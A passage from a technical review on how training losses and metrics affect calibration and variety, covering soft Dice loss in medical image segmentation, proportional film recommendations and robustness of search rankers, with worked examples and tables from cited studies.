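The overconfidence comes from soft Dice's factor p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1. Log loss has no such factor. Its push is 1 − p for a lesion pixel and p for a background pixel. If a network gives a lesion pixel a probability of 0.001, log loss pushes the score up with a force of 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. Under soft Dice, the factor is only about 0.001, so training hardly corrects the mistake.

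Now take a group of pixels that the network can't tell apart, of which a share r are lesion. The network has to give them all the same probability. Under log loss, the upward and downward pushes balance when r(1 − p) = (1 − r)p, which means p = r, so the prediction is calibrated. Under soft Dice, the average push is

p(1 − p)[r(2 − D) − (1 − r)D]/T = p(1 − p)(2r − D)/T

Unless r equals D/2, half the current Dice value, this is zero only at p = 0 or p = 1. Training pushes the prediction towards 1 if 2r − D is positive, meaning r is above D/2, and towards 0 if it is negative. This dividing line is the same as the best cut-off for F1, but here training applies it to the probabilities themselves.

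Suppose D is 0.8 and 45% of a group's pixels are lesion. The upward push on the prediction is proportional to 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54 and the downward push to 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the prediction moves toward 1. If 35% are lesion, the upward figure is 0.42 and the downward figure is 0.52, so the prediction moves toward 0. With log loss, the predictions would settle at 0.45 and 0.35.

The threshold also rises as the network improves. While D is below 0.7, training raises p for the group with 35% lesion pixels. Once D passes 0.7, training lowers p instead, but by then p may be so close to 1 that it barely changes.

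### Larger masks and biased volumes

*Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (Nordström, Maki and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for the best possible solution. The predictions that minimise the soft-Dice loss are 1 wherever the true probability is above half the best achievable Dice score, and 0 wherever it is below. This threshold is never above 0.5, so the best mask for Dice contains every pixel that a calibrated model would mark with a cut-off of 0.5, and often more.

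Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels in three groups. Lesion makes up 90% of the first group of 100 pixels, 45% of the second group of 100, and 1% of the remaining 800. The lesion covers 143 pixels in total.

| Prediction | First group | Second group | Rest | Predicted lesion pixels | Soft Dice value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 143 | 0.71 |
| Mask from a cut-off of 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.74 |
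| Best mask for Dice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 200 | 0.79 |

Predicting the true probabilities gives the right volume but the worst soft Dice value. Optimizing soft Dice therefore worsens calibration, whereas optimizing AUC only leaves it unconstrained.

The best mask for Dice is 40% too large here, but it can also be too small. Nordström and colleagues prove that if the lesion covers an expected share v of the image, the best mask covers between v² of the image and the whole image. It covers the whole image when every pixel has the same probability v, as with Lipton and colleagues' uninformative model. It covers only v² when a tiny part of the image is certainly lesion and the rest of the expected volume is spread thinly over everything else. With v = 1%, the mask could then cover as little as 0.01% of the image.

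To test the theory without a network, Nordström and colleagues adjusted the score of each pixel directly. They used scans from 19 patients in which five experts had each outlined nine pelvic organs and structures. They treated the share of experts who included a pixel in a structure as the true probability that it belonged there. After 200 steps, the predictions matched the theoretical masks almost exactly for all nine structures. A real network can't set each pixel's score independently, so this confirms which predictions the loss favors but not how closely a trained network would match them.

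Nordström and colleagues also prove that as the soft Dice loss approaches its minimum, any fixed cut-off between 0 and 1 gives a nearly optimal mask. This is a drawback for doctors, because moving the cut-off then barely changes the mask. In *Calibrating the Dice loss to handle neural network overconfidence*, Yeung, Rundo and colleagues (2021) moved the cut-off of a Dice-trained network from 0.05 to 0.95 on photographs of the retina, and the precision and recall for blood vessels barely changed. A doctor who was willing to accept more false alarms to catch more of the faint vessels would have had to train another network.

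### A gradient that grows with the error

To fix this, Lux and colleagues replace the factor p(1 − p) with the size of the error. The upward push on a lesion pixel becomes (1 − p)(2 − D)/T, and the downward push on a background pixel becomes pD/T. They prove that no ordinary loss function has these derivatives, so they program the derivatives directly. An extra factor weakens both pushes when p is very near 0 or 1.

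They designed the change to produce calibrated predictions, as log loss does, but the balance point is slightly different. For a group with lesion share r, the pushes balance when

p/(1 − p) = (2 − D)/D × r/(1 − r)

At D = 0.8, this multiplies the true odds by 1.5, so a share of 45% gives a prediction of 0.55 and a share of 10% gives 0.14. The predictions are too high but no longer extreme. A share of D/2 gives a prediction of 0.5, so the usual cut-off produces the best mask for Dice.

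They tested the method on four datasets: INbreast (107 mammograms showing masses), FIVES (800 retinal photographs), BraTS (brain scans showing metastases), and KiTS (CT scans of kidney tumours). For each loss, they tried 25 random combinations of training settings on the two-dimensional images and 10 on the three-dimensional scans. They selected runs by Dice on validation data, and reported the average of the best five for INbreast and FIVES and the single best run for the other two.

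| Training | INbreast ECE | INbreast Dice | FIVES ECE | FIVES Dice | BraTS ECE | BraTS Dice | KiTS ECE | KiTS Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.0038 | 0.662 | 0.0043 | 0.875 | not reported | not reported | 0.0019 | 0.648 |
| Soft Dice | 0.0058 | 0.649 | 0.0162 | 0.880 | 0.0009 | 0.695 | 0.0033 | 0.766 |
| Log loss + soft Dice | 0.0049 | 0.718 | 0.0103 | 0.880 | 0.0007 | 0.731 | 0.0029 | 0.758 |
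| Soft Dice, altered gradient | 0.0026 | 0.743 | 0.0044 | 0.876 | 0.0005 | 0.710 | 0.0022 | 0.740 |
| Log loss + soft Dice, altered gradient | 0.0023 | 0.744 | 0.0045 | 0.877 | 0.0005 | 0.732 | 0.0017 | 0.768 |

Networks trained with soft Dice loss were worse calibrated than those trained with log loss on all three datasets with results for both, but their Dice scores were much better only on KiTS. On FIVES, soft Dice raised the Dice score by half a percentage point and nearly quadrupled the expected calibration error (ECE). On true vessel pixels, the network scored the vessel class 56 higher than the background class on average, which corresponds to a vessel probability within about 10⁻²⁴ of 1.

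The Dice-trained networks produced useful masks, but their probabilities had a worse log loss than a constant forecast that gives every pixel the average tumour share. The networks' log loss was 0.023 on the BraTS scans and 0.058 on KiTS. The constant forecast would have a log loss of about 0.013 and 0.041, if the test scans have the same tumour share as the whole dataset.

The altered gradient lowered ECE in every comparison with the same loss unaltered. Its effect on Dice is less certain. The gain of more than 9 points on INbreast comes from only 22 test images, and the average results of the best runs varied by about 3 points. On KiTS, training on soft Dice with the altered gradient lowered Dice from 0.766 to 0.740, but this compares only one run of each. Adding log loss raised it to 0.768. Choosing runs by Dice may also have favoured some poorly calibrated networks.

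### Why the calibration errors look tiny

In a scan, an ECE of 0.0058 is compatible with large errors, although it would be excellent for a model that predicts patients' risks. This is because ECE weights each group of predictions by its number of pixels. If predictions are off by 30 percentage points on the 1% of pixels near a lesion and exactly right everywhere else, ECE is 0.003. A network that gave every pixel of the BraTS scans a tumour probability of 0 would have an ECE of about 0.0017.

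*Confidence is Not Reliability* (2026) warns that such overall measures can hide failures in particular parts of a tumour. Lux and colleagues therefore also computed ECE on the "active region", which contains only true lesion pixels and those the network marked as lesion. On INbreast, it was 0.32 for log loss, 0.40 for soft Dice and 0.24 for soft Dice with the altered gradient. On KiTS, the figures were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.26, so log loss no longer had an advantage over soft Dice.

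These figures exaggerate the problem because the choice of pixels depends on their labels. Suppose a perfectly calibrated network assigns a 20% lesion probability to a group of pixels, and 20% of them are lesion. With a cut-off of 0.5, it marks none of them, so only the group's lesion pixels enter the active region. The measured error for those pixels is 80 percentage points, despite the perfect calibration.

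Mehrtash, Wells and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Calibration and Predictive Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Medical Image Segmentation*, used a better compromise. They drew a box around the organ or tumour, widened it by 8 mm on each side within the slice, and measured calibration on everything inside. The box excludes most of the easy background but keeps the difficult background near the border. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, add a measure that gives every non-empty bin equal weight and another that depends on the distance from the border.

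### Early evidence on log loss and Dice

Mehrtash and colleagues were among the first to compare the two losses systematically. They trained 100 networks with each loss on each of three segmentation tasks: brain tumours, the chambers and muscle of the heart, and the prostate. Single networks trained on Dice generally produced better masks than those trained on log loss. On the prostate, their average Dice score was 0.88, against 0.83.

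The calibration results don't clearly support the paper's conclusion that log loss was better on all three tasks. On brain tumours, networks trained with log loss had an ECE of 8.1%, against 13.2% for those trained with Dice. On the prostate, Dice had the lower ECE, 5.7% against 8.1%, although the networks trained with log loss still scored better when calibration was measured by log loss (0.40 against 0.74). For the heart, the calibration figures given for Dice are identical to those for the brain, which looks like a copying error.

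Mehrtash and colleagues also weighted the log loss by the inverse frequency of each class, so predicting the true probabilities no longer minimized it. If an organ fills 10% of the pixels, this weighting multiplies the odds by 9, so a pixel with a 30% chance of belonging to the organ gets a prediction of 79%. The comparison therefore understates how well calibrated models trained with ordinary log loss are.

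### Mixed losses, DSC++ and soft labels

Many developers add log loss to soft Dice. As Kirscher and colleagues note, nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation package, gives the two equal weight by default. With small lesions, however, equal weights don't mean equal influence. Log loss is an average over all N pixels, while soft Dice divides by the much smaller T. The pushes on a group balance when

r − p + (N/T) × p(1 − p)(2r − D) = 0

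If the network predicts about the right volume and the lesion fills 10% of the image, N/T is 5 and the prediction for the earlier group (r = 0.45, D = 0.8) settles at 0.57. If the lesion fills 1%, N/T is 50 and it settles at 0.90. This fits Lux and colleagues' KiTS results, where the ECE was 0.0033 for soft Dice, 0.0019 for log loss and 0.0029 for their sum, which is much closer to soft Dice. A developer can give log loss more weight, but the right weight depends on the size of the lesions.

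Yeung and colleagues' DSC++ loss changes soft Dice itself by raising each pixel's error to a power γ:

DSC++ loss = 1 − 2Σpᵢyᵢ / (2Σpᵢyᵢ + Σ(pᵢ(1 − yᵢ))^γ + Σ((1 − pᵢ)yᵢ)^γ)

With γ = 1, this is soft Dice. With γ = 2, the recommended value, a background pixel with a prediction of 0.9 counts as an error of 0.81, while one with 0.1 counts as 0.01. On the retina photographs, this reduced log loss from 0.204 to 0.041 and left Dice almost unchanged (0.804 and 0.808). DSC++ also lowered log loss on five other datasets. Changing the cut-off could again trade recall against precision. At 0.2 the network found 92% of the vessel pixels, and at 0.8 its precision was 92%.

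With γ = 2 and yes-or-no labels, the denominator simplifies to Σpᵢ² + Σyᵢ, which makes DSC++ the same as an older version of soft Dice that squares the predictions. Its balance point is p = r/D, where D is now the value of this squared version. At D = 0.8, a share r of 45% gives p = 0.56, but any group with a share above 80% still ends up at 1. Log loss heavily penalizes predictions that are completely certain and wrong, which may be why DSC++ still had a log loss of 0.0187 on Lux and colleagues' BraTS scans, compared with 0.0055 for soft Dice with the altered gradient.

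Another repair uses disagreement between experts. If three of six doctors include a pixel in a tumour, its label can be 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. Ordinary soft Dice can't use such soft labels properly, as Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dice Semimetric Losses*. For a single pixel labelled 0.5, the loss is 0.5 if the network predicts 0.5 and only 0.33 if it predicts 1. They propose

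Loss = Σ|pᵢ − yᵢ| / (Σpᵢ + Σyᵢ)

This loss is zero when every prediction equals its label. With yes-or-no labels, it is identical to soft Dice, so it helps only if the labels already include the uncertainty.

They tested it, mixed with log loss, on seven tasks with three to seven experts each. Training on an average of the experts' outlines that gave less weight to outliers, instead of on their majority vote, raised the average Dice from 0.768 to 0.799 and lowered ECE from 0.57% to 0.29%. More than half of the gain in Dice came from a kidney task with only 24 cases. Label smoothing, which moves every label slightly away from 0 or 1, did almost as well, with a Dice of 0.792 and an ECE of 0.35%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discouraging extreme predictions, regardless of where the experts disagree.

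### Ensembles and post-hoc maps

Developers can also keep the Dice loss and average the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. Mehrtash and colleagues found that averaging five Dice-trained networks cut log loss by 66% on the prostate and 62% on brain tumours. With 50 networks, ECE on the prostate fell from 5.7% to 2.0%, and Dice rose from 0.88 to 0.90.

An ensemble's average prediction can be moderate even if each network's prediction is extreme, as long as the networks disagree. But their disagreement comes from randomness in training, so the average need not match the true probability. If 45% of the pixels in a group are lesion and every network predicts a probability near 1 for them, the average is also near 1. Kirscher and colleagues note that ensembles often remain miscalibrated.

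Post-hoc calibration has a similar limit. In the 1,000-pixel example, the best mask for Dice gives the same prediction to groups with lesion shares of 90% and 45%, so any calibration map must also give both groups the same probability, at best 67.5%. Real networks don't output exactly 0 or 1, so their scores may still partly rank pixels by lesion probability.

Calibration can also change the segmentation mask. Kirscher and colleagues fitted calibration maps by minimizing log loss on 50 images from each of three datasets, covering brain tumours, street scenes and aerial photographs of roads. Some maps changed which class had the highest probability and lowered Dice. They attribute this to the difference between the training and calibration losses, and to overfitting on few images. They instead propose a separate map for each predicted class, constrained so that the class keeps the highest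 probability. They report that these maps still calibrate well, including on artificially corrupted images.

With two classes, however, a map that preserves the best mask for Dice can't always be fully calibrated. That mask includes pixels with true probabilities between D/2 and 0.5, and a cut-off of 0.5 keeps those pixels only if their predictions are above 0.5. A developer can avoid this conflict by lowering the cut-off after calibration, as in Lipton and colleagues' theorem, or by storing the mask separately from the probabilities.

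*Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (Viti and Holler, 2026) presents a recalibration method with a proven limit on its error. The method sorts pixels into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of lesion pixels observed in its bin. Neighbouring pixels tend to have the same label, so the many pixels in a scan provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. The bound accounts for this and is still tight with 50 calibration images.

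A bound on calibration error doesn't guarantee useful probabilities, though. Viti and Holler choose bins that contain equal numbers of pixels. If lesions fill 1% of the scans and there are ten bins, lesion pixels can make up at most 10% of any bin, so no pixel gets a probability above 10%. Assigning higher probabilities to small lesions would require many more bins, with fewer pixels in each.

### Scans that differ from the training data

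Most of these tests used training and test images from the same source, but hospitals differ in their scanners and patients. Lux and colleagues warn that post-hoc calibration tends to get worse when scanners or patients change, and Yeung and colleagues left open whether DSC++ stays calibrated in that case.

Mehrtash and colleagues' brain test is a partial exception, because the training scans came from one university and the test scans from other institutions. Averaging 50 Dice-trained networks lowered ECE on this test from 13.2% to 3.7%. Mehrtash and colleagues also used the ensemble's average uncertainty over the predicted region to flag bad masks. This measure identified most of the badly segmented prostate scans, many of which were taken with a type of scanner coil absent from the training data.

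Galdran, Carneiro and González Ballester (2022), in *On the Optimal Combination of Cross-Entropy and Soft Dice Losses*, studied a simpler change. They trained networks on photographs of foot ulcers and images of bowel polyps, all containing a lesion, and then tested them on sets that also included lesion-free images. A network scored 1 on a lesion-free image if it marked nothing and 0 if it marked anything. The table gives the average Dice for ResNet50, one of their eight architectures.

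| Training | Ulcers, always present | Ulcers, some absent | Polyps, always present | Polyps, some absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.764 | 0.680 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| Soft Dice | 0.769 | 0.652 | 0.888 | 0.812 |
| Log loss + soft Dice | 0.781 | 0.650 | 0.907 | 0.852 |
| Log loss, then soft Dice for the last 10% of training | 0.770 | 0.683 | 0.901 | 0.897 |

The sum of the two losses did best of these four when every image had a lesion, but log loss did better when some images had none. In the second polyp test, 9% of the images had no polyp. The network trained on log loss left 7% of images unmarked, the one trained on the sum left 4%, and the one trained on soft Dice left 1%. The tests with lesion-free images used ensembles of five networks, so averaging the networks' predictions did not solve the problem.

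The theory of F1 suggests an explanation. The best mask for Dice always includes the pixel most likely to be part of a lesion, however low that probability, because marking nothing guarantees a score of 0 when a lesion is present. Training only on images with lesions therefore favors marking something in every image. Adding lesion-free images would not fix this under soft Dice alone. As Galdran and colleagues note, the loss for such an image is at its maximum unless the network predicts exactly 0 everywhere. The network therefore learns almost nothing from these images, as with softmax loss on a list without clicks.

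## Film recommendation: accuracy and the loss of variety

Researchers usually judge a list of recommended films by how many of them the user goes on to watch. Raising that number can narrow the list, because the safest choices for someone who mostly watches romances are all romances. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) described this problem and proposed that a list should represent each of a user's interests in proportion to their past viewing. Steck called such lists "calibrated", though "proportional" is clearer because "calibrated" usually means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

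### Why the most accurate list is all romance

Steck's example is a user who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. Suppose a recommender knows these proportions but nothing about individual films, and a slot in the list counts as correct if its genre matches that of the next film the user watches. A romance is then correct 70% of the time and an action film 30% of the time. On average, a list of ten romances is correct in 70% of its slots, while a list of seven romances and three action films is correct in 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. Each action film that replaces a romance lowers the expected score, so maximizing this metric removes variety from the list.

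Real recommenders use information about individual films, but they can still list only romances. The chance that the user watches a particular film is the chance of choosing its genre times the chance of choosing that film within the genre. Using MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, Steck estimated that the top film in a genre is about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. The user is 70/30 = 2.33 times as likely to choose romance as action, so even the tenth romance is a more likely choice than the top action film, and romances fill all ten places. If romances made up 65% of the user's viewing instead of 70%, the ratio would be 1.86 and the top action film would make the list.

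Even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce a list that omits 30% of what the user watches. Steck imagines a user who picks a genre first and then a film, and a model that has learned the probabilities of both choices exactly. Drawing films according to those probabilities would give about 70% romance, but sorting them by probability gives the all-romance list.

### Re-ranking towards past proportions

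Steck's remedy leaves the recommender alone and re-ranks its output. It measures the distance between p, each genre's share of the user's past viewing, and q, its share of the list, with a formula called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Distance = Σ p log(p/q)

A film with several genres is split equally among them. Steck also mixes 1% of p into q so that the distance stays finite when a genre is missing. For the 70/30 user, a ten-film list has a distance of 0 with three action films, 0.03 with two, 0.15 with one and 1.13 with none, so omitting a genre increases the distance far more than under-representing it.

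The re-ranked list should maximise

(1 − λ) × (sum of the films' scores) − λ × distance

where λ sets the weight on proportions. Checking every possible list would take too long, so a greedy method starts with an empty list and keeps adding the film that raises the total most. For a closely related objective, this reaches at least 63% of the best possible value, and the same guarantee holds for the first few films on their own, which are often all that a user sees.

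Suppose every romance has a score of 0.7 and every action film 0.3. The greedy list of ten is all romance at λ = 0.2 and has one action film at λ = 0.5, two at 0.9 and three at 0.95. Each action film lowers the total score by the same amount, but the first removes most of the distance and later ones remove less.

Steck tested the method on MovieLens, counting a film as watched if the user gave it four stars or more. This left about 10 million viewings by 140,000 users. He held out 1% of the viewings and trained a matrix-factorisation model, which describes each user and each film by 50 numbers and scores a film by how well the two sets match. He tuned the model for recall, the share of held-out films that appear in the recommended list.

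| λ | Recall, top 10 | Distance, top 10 | Recall, top 50 | Distance, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

Setting λ to 0.2 reduced the distance in the top ten by 31% without changing recall. At λ = 0.5, the distance fell by 60% and recall by 5%. At 0.99, Steck's default, recall in the top ten fell by more than half. In the top 50, the same setting reduced the distance by 95% and recall by only 10%, because longer lists have more room for minor interests. Steck therefore suggests using a higher λ further down the list, so that the first few films hardly change.

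The experiment has no comparison model tuned for something other than recall, so it doesn't show how much of the original imbalance came from tuning for accuracy. Recall on past data may also exaggerate what users lose, because recommending an action film that a user would have enjoyed but never came across counts as a miss.

A proportional list can still lack variety. Someone who has watched only romances gets only romances, and Steck warns that such lists can confine users to their past interests. He suggests mixing a small share of every genre into the target proportions.

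### If the user watches only one film

*Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, by Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), attributes the conflict between accuracy and diversity to metrics that count every relevant item in a list, even though someone choosing a film for the evening usually watches only one. If the list already has nine romances, a tenth adds little, but a first action film helps whenever the user wants one.

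In their model, the user wants exactly one genre at a time, here romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. Films of the other genre are worth nothing. Films of the wanted genre have random values that the recommender cannot predict. Suppose these values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that most films are modest and a few are very good. The best of n such films has an expected value of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. If the user watches only the best film, a list with a romances and b action films is worth

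0.7 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a) + 0.3 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/b)

| List of ten | Expected value if every film counts | Expected value if only the best film counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romances | 7.0 | 2.050 |
| 7 romances, 3 action films | 5.8 | 2.365 |
| 5 romances, 5 action films | 5.0 | 2.283 |

When every film counts, the all-romance list scores highest, and its value of 7.0 and the proportional list's 5.8 match Steck's 70% and 58%. The proportional list scores highest when only the best film counts. In that case, each new film adds its genre's probability divided by the number of films of that genre in the list, including the new one, so the best list is built by always choosing the film that adds the most. Many parliaments use the same rule, the D'Hondt method, to divide seats among parties.

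For long lists, Peng and colleagues replace the sums with logarithms and maximise 0.7 log a + 0.3 log b. At the maximum, 0.7/a = 0.3/b, so the list is 70% romance. In this model, the proportional list is the most useful one, so it needs no separate justification. Much the same reasoning applies when a language model gives several answers and the user needs only one good one.

### When proportions are the wrong target

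The exact match with past proportions depends on the exponential distribution. Peng and colleagues prove that for other distributions, as the list gets longer, each genre's best share becomes proportional to its probability raised to a power γ, which depends on how common exceptional films are.

| Values of films in the wanted genre | γ | Best long list for the 70/30 user |
|---|---|---|
| Either satisfying or not, with equal chances for every film | 0 | 50% romance |
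| Spread evenly between zero and a maximum | 1/2 | 60% romance |
| Exponential | 1 | 70% romance |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto distribution with α = 2) | 2 | 84% romance |
| Heavier-tailed (Pareto distribution with α = 1.5) | 3 | 93% romance |

If values have a maximum, a long list will already contain a romance close to it, so adding more hardly helps. If the distribution of values has a heavy tail, the next romance could always be far better than all the others, so adding more is still worthwhile.

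The best shares also change if users are pickier about one genre. Suppose a user who wants a romance has a 50% chance of liking any given romance, but a user who wants an action film has a 20% chance of liking any given action film. In a very long list, the best share of action films is 76%, however often the user wants each genre. Peng and colleagues compare this to supermarkets, which give more space to ice cream than to milk because shoppers have more specific tastes in ice cream.

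Most of these results describe very long lists, and short lists can be quite different. Suppose a user likes each film of the wanted genre with the same probability q, and the list has nine romances. A tenth romance adds 0.7 × q × (1 − q)⁹ to the chance of finding a film the user likes, and a first action film adds 0.3 × q. The romance adds more whenever q is below about 9%. The best list of ten is then all romance, even for someone who watches only one film. The argument for variety therefore holds only when the list already has a good chance of satisfying the user's main interest.

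A metric that counts every hit can still favour some variety if the recommender can identify the best films, because it eventually runs out of strong romances. If popularity within a genre followed a power law, falling at the rate Steck measured, the first action film would appear in fourteenth place, and action films would make up about 7% of a very long list.

The model also assumes that each film has one genre and that the user wants only one genre at a time. It shows that a better metric could remove the conflict between accuracy and variety, but the right amount of variety depends on facts about users that nobody can infer from the proportions of genres they watched in the past.

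### Users with niche tastes

Lists can also favour popular titles too much, which particularly affects people who like obscure ones. In *A Study on Accuracy, Miscalibration, and Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Kowald, Mayr and colleagues (2023) took 3,000 users from each of three datasets (films, anime and music). They divided each dataset's users into three equal groups by the share of popular items in their histories, counting the top 20% of items as popular. The table shows the results for a matrix-factorisation model. Precision is the share of recommended items that the user rated above average, and distance is again the divergence from past genre proportions. Excess popularity is how much more popular the recommended items were than those in the users' histories.

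| Measure | Niche users | Middle group | Mainstream users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: precision | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Films: distance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Films: excess popularity | 57% | 37% | 22% |
| Anime: precision | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Anime: distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Anime: excess popularity | 87% | 35% | 13% |
| Music: precision | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Music: distance | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
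| Music: excess popularity | 10% | 17% | 33% |

For films and anime, niche users had the worst results on all three measures, and the other four algorithms tested produced the same pattern. Music was an exception on excess popularity, which was lowest for niche users. Kowald and colleagues think this is because people play the same artists repeatedly, while the measure gives an artist played once as much weight as one played a thousand times.

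The study doesn't show that ranking metrics cause these differences, because all five algorithms predicted ratings and the researchers did no new tuning. One algorithm adds a user's average tendency to a film's average rating, so it puts films in the same order for everyone. On the film data, its distances for the three groups were 0.78, 0.71 and 0.63, the same as for matrix factorisation. Matrix factorisation, which is meant to personalise recommendations, therefore matched users' genres no better than a fixed ranking did.

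Lack of data is a likely cause of the bias towards popular titles. Few people watch an obscure film, so a recommender has little data on who would like it and recommends hits instead. If so, more accurate recommendations could increase variety, as a large experiment at Netflix later suggested.

### Live tests

Most research on proportional lists doesn't show whether they make users better off. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) surveyed 53 papers and found that 88% used only past data. Four papers reported user studies and one reported a live test. In the largest user study, with 500 people, re-ranking steered participants towards less popular and lower-budget films without lowering their ratings of the recommendations. In another, with 40 Spotify users, changing the popularity of the recommended songs had no significant effect on satisfaction. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach also point out that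 averages can hide users who are worse off with re-ranking.

The only live test took place at TV 2, a Norwegian broadcaster with a streaming service. In *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) re-ranked films to match each user's past mix of popular and obscure titles, rather than their mix of genres. The standard settings had little effect. Few users scrolled far enough to see the films that had moved up, and the top 20% of films counted as popular, which classed most users as mainstream, so fewer than 30% saw any change. The researchers therefore re-ranked only the first five places and used a stricter definition of popularity.

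Klimashevskaia and colleagues compared each version of the re-ranker with the existing recommender for about a month. When the top 5% of films counted as popular, the click rate rose by 1.25%. When only the top 2.5% counted, it fell by 4.18%. In a third version, the re-ranker inserted less popular films at random, regardless of relevance to the user, and the click rate rose by 2.25%. Only the last result was clearly significant (p = 0.02, against 0.06 and 0.05 for the first two, all from one-sided tests). The researchers suggest that users may simply have been curious about unfamiliar films. If so, the extra clicks are weak evidence about whether matching people's past tastes helps them.

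At Spotify, choosing the mix of music and podcasts based on context worked better than matching the user's past proportions. In *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits*, Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on the home page. The control version used Steck's method, with proportions from the user's last 90 days. The new version predicted which mix would make the user most likely to play something, given the time of day, the device and other information. It raised the rate at which displayed items led to plays by 3.9% overall and by 36.6% for podcasts, and total listening time by 1.3%. The training target was whether the user played anything on the page, so playing a second item made no difference to it, much as in the one-film model of Peng and colleagues. No group in the live test received a list ranked for accuracy alone, so the test doesn't show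 whether Steck's method improves on such a list.

*Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on similar reasoning that YouTube tried. The method fills each place on the page as if the user had rejected everything above it. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user wants a video from an unfamiliar channel, and such a video would satisfy half the users who want one. If the user rejects it, the chance that they wanted an unfamiliar channel falls to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 43%, so the next place is more likely to go to a familiar channel.

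In the live test, daily users rose by 0.05% and a measure of enjoyment based partly on surveys rose by 0.09%. Users also watched videos on more topics. As the researchers made the method stronger, variety kept increasing and predicted relevance kept falling, but the number of daily users peaked at a middle setting. The rejection rule may not have caused the gains, because the published formula multiplies the earlier belief by a ratio that equals 1 under the paper's own definitions, so the belief never changes. Either YouTube's system used different estimates, or the gains came from matching videos to what the user wanted at that moment.

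Two other tests had opposite results. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that a method for recovering neglected interests raised daily users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou by 0.07% and the number of interests in which users were active by 0.10%. In *Beyond Centralization* (2026), users could switch on a more varied ranking, and its click rate was 3.3 percentage points below the 65.4% for standard personalisation. Users who choose variety may differ from those who don't, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised test.

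*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which compared two versions of Netflix's recommender among 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One version stayed frozen, and the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. Although none of the improvements targeted less popular titles, recommendations and viewing moved away from the top 5% of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones. Viewing time rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each user played by 1.2%. The least popular half of the catalogue gained very little, probably because even the better system had too little data about it.

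These results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between engagement and variety, although they concern the popularity of titles, not the balance of genres in each user's list. It is uncertain whether users got more enjoyment from what they watched. They gave more positive ratings in total and watched more titles for at least half an hour, but both figures fell slightly as a share of the titles they started. Aridor and colleagues think this may be because better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped.

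## Rare classes, hard queries and altered inputs

Developers usually compare rankers by their mean NDCG over many queries, and the mean can rise while some queries get much worse. For example, if an update to a search engine raises NDCG from 0.50 to 0.53 for each of 95 queries and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.20 for each of 5 others, the mean still rises to about 0.51.

Optimising such a mean could therefore worsen performance on hard or rare cases, and perhaps also on unfamiliar or altered inputs (robustness). But log loss is an average too, and networks trained on it also fail on such inputs. Only experiments that hold the model fixed and change the loss can show whether ranking metrics cause these failures. In search, ranking losses mostly do better in these experiments, while the results for AUC conflict.

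### What an average hides

Search researchers sometimes report a geometric mean, which falls more sharply when a few queries do very badly. But in the example above, the geometric mean also rises, to 0.505. It would fall only if the five queries dropped below about 0.165. The share of queries with no relevant result in the top ten is a more direct measure.

NDCG limits how much one query can matter, because it can't fall below 0. If one query in 1,000 fails completely, the mean falls by at most 0.001. Log loss and the pairwise logistic and softmax losses have no upper limit, so training a ranker on any of them still strongly favors fixing its worst mistakes.

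Ordinary training can also produce a model that is much less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to predict the star ratings of reviews by minimising the average loss, with no ranking involved. On Amazon reviews by 1,334 users who were not in the training data, the model's average accuracy was 71.9%, but its accuracy was 53.3% for the user at the 10th percentile and 12.0% for the lowest-scoring user. With 75 reviews per user, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65% if the model were equally accurate for everyone, so much of the difference between users is real.

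### Old and new search rankers

The broadest test of robustness in search comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?*. They compared eleven rankers of three kinds:

- BM25 and QL, two older formulas that score documents by matching the words of the query.
- Prank, RankSVM and LambdaMART, which learn to combine hand-made features such as the BM25 score.
- Six neural networks, including BERT and ColBERT, which start from a language model pretrained on large amounts of text.

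The table shows how four of the rankers performed on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries that mostly have one relevant document. The figures are mean reciprocal ranks, except in the first column. A query scores 1 if the relevant document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

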